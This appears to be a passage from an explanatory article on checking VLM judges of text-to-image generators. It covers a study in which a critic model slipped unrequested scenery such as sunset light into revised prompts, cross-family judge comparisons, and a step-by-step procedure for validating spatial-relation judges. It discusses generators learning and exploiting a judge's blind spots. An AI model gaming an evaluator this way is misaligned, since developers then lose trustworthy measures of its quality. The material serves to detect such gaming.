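The rise from 28% to 98% on positions probably overstates the improvement, because GenEval and the reward both measure positions from detector boxes and may share some errors. Accuracy on complex relations rose less, from 22% to 43%. The reward matched people's verdicts on only 79% of 500 pictures, so a generator trained on it could still learn the reward's mistakes. The best of the other scoring models in that test matched people's verdicts on 74%.

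#### A second judge in the Hindsight Twins study

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* that training can also pass on a VLM's habits. In their experiments, a VLM critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, identified the mistake in a failed image and wrote a fuller prompt. They then trained the generator to respond to the original prompt more as it would to the fuller one. But in 59% to 74% of its revisions, the critic also added scenery or lighting details that weren't in the original prompt.

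To measure the effect, the researchers told the critic to favour sunset light. Training with one existing method raised Qwen-Image-2512's Soft-TIFA score from 31.8% to 37.6%, but at least 82% of the model's pictures then had sunset light. Soft-TIFA covers only what the prompt requests, so unrequested sunset light doesn't lower the score.

Their own method, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write the fuller prompt with a gap in it. The researchers fill the gap once with the correct detail, such as "four" monkeys, and once with the mistake in the picture, such as "three". The rest of the wording is identical. At each step of drawing, a generator predicts how to change a noisy image, and training aims for

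prediction(original prompt) + k × [prediction(correct version) − prediction(mistaken version)],

where k sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting one prediction from the other largely cancels the added scenery. With the sunset-loving critic, Qwen-Image-2512 reached 49.3%, and sunsets stayed about as rare as before training.

Li and colleagues measured these gains with a main judge from the same model family as their critic, Qwen3-VL. As a precaution, they also scored the pictures with InternVL3.5-38B and GenEval's detector. The table gives scores before and after training with the ordinary critic.

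| Generator | Main judge, Qwen3-VL-8B | Second judge, InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

The gains can't be compared in size because GenEval uses different and easier prompts. But all nine scores rose, so the generators probably didn't just learn to score well with one family of judges.

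The measures didn't always agree. After twelve rounds of training with the existing method described above and the ordinary critic, FLUX.2-klein's Soft-TIFA score had risen from 23.5% to between 27% and 29%, but its GenEval score had fallen from 76.4% to 72.6%. A researcher who looked only at Soft-TIFA, which relies on a VLM, would have concluded that training had helped. GenEval's detector rejects some correct pictures in styles it handles poorly, so we would need human labels to determine which measure was right.

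Changing the prompts doesn't solve this problem. DynT2I-Eval continuously generates new prompts from about a trillion possible combinations, so developers can't tune a generator to a fixed list. But a generator that has learned what one judge misses can exploit that on new prompts too.

### A procedure for checking a judge

The following procedure is for anyone who plans to rely on a judge's verdicts about spatial relations.

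1. Draw a random sample of pictures from each generator, with a fixed number for every relation. Spread the object classes evenly over the relations, and include some thin, rare and easily confused objects. If there are too many classes to check one by one, put similar ones into groups.

2. Have at least three people answer a separate question about each object and each relation, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Keep a record of the pictures they disagree about, because a judge can't be expected to match people on those.

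3. Ask the judge the same questions in positive wording, and pass a picture only if every answer is right.

4. Mirror the pictures for "left of" and "right of" and ask again. The judge's answer about the relation should reverse, and its answers about the objects should stay the same. Mirrored pictures for "above" and "below" are a useful control, since none of the answers should change. Mirroring doesn't affect depth either, so for "in front of" the check is to swap the two names in the question. The judge shouldn't answer "yes" to both versions.

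5. Report precision, recall and specificity for each relation and each group of classes, with the number of pictures behind each figure. If a judge rejects 80 of 100 wrong pictures, the margin of error on its specificity is about 8 points either way. A generator that is right 90% of the time produces only about 100 wrong pictures in 1,000, so natural mistakes may be scarce. Mirrored pictures can add more, but they contain only swapped objects and need a separate line in the results.

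6. Publish the judge's raw score next to an estimate that combines it with the human labels. If two generators are closer than the margin of error, treat them as tied.

7. Repeat the check for every new generator, and after any training that used a judge's scores. In the second case, use a judge from a different family from the one used in training, and have people label some pictures that both judges accept as well as those they disagree about. Mistakes that the two judges share will be among the pictures they both accept.
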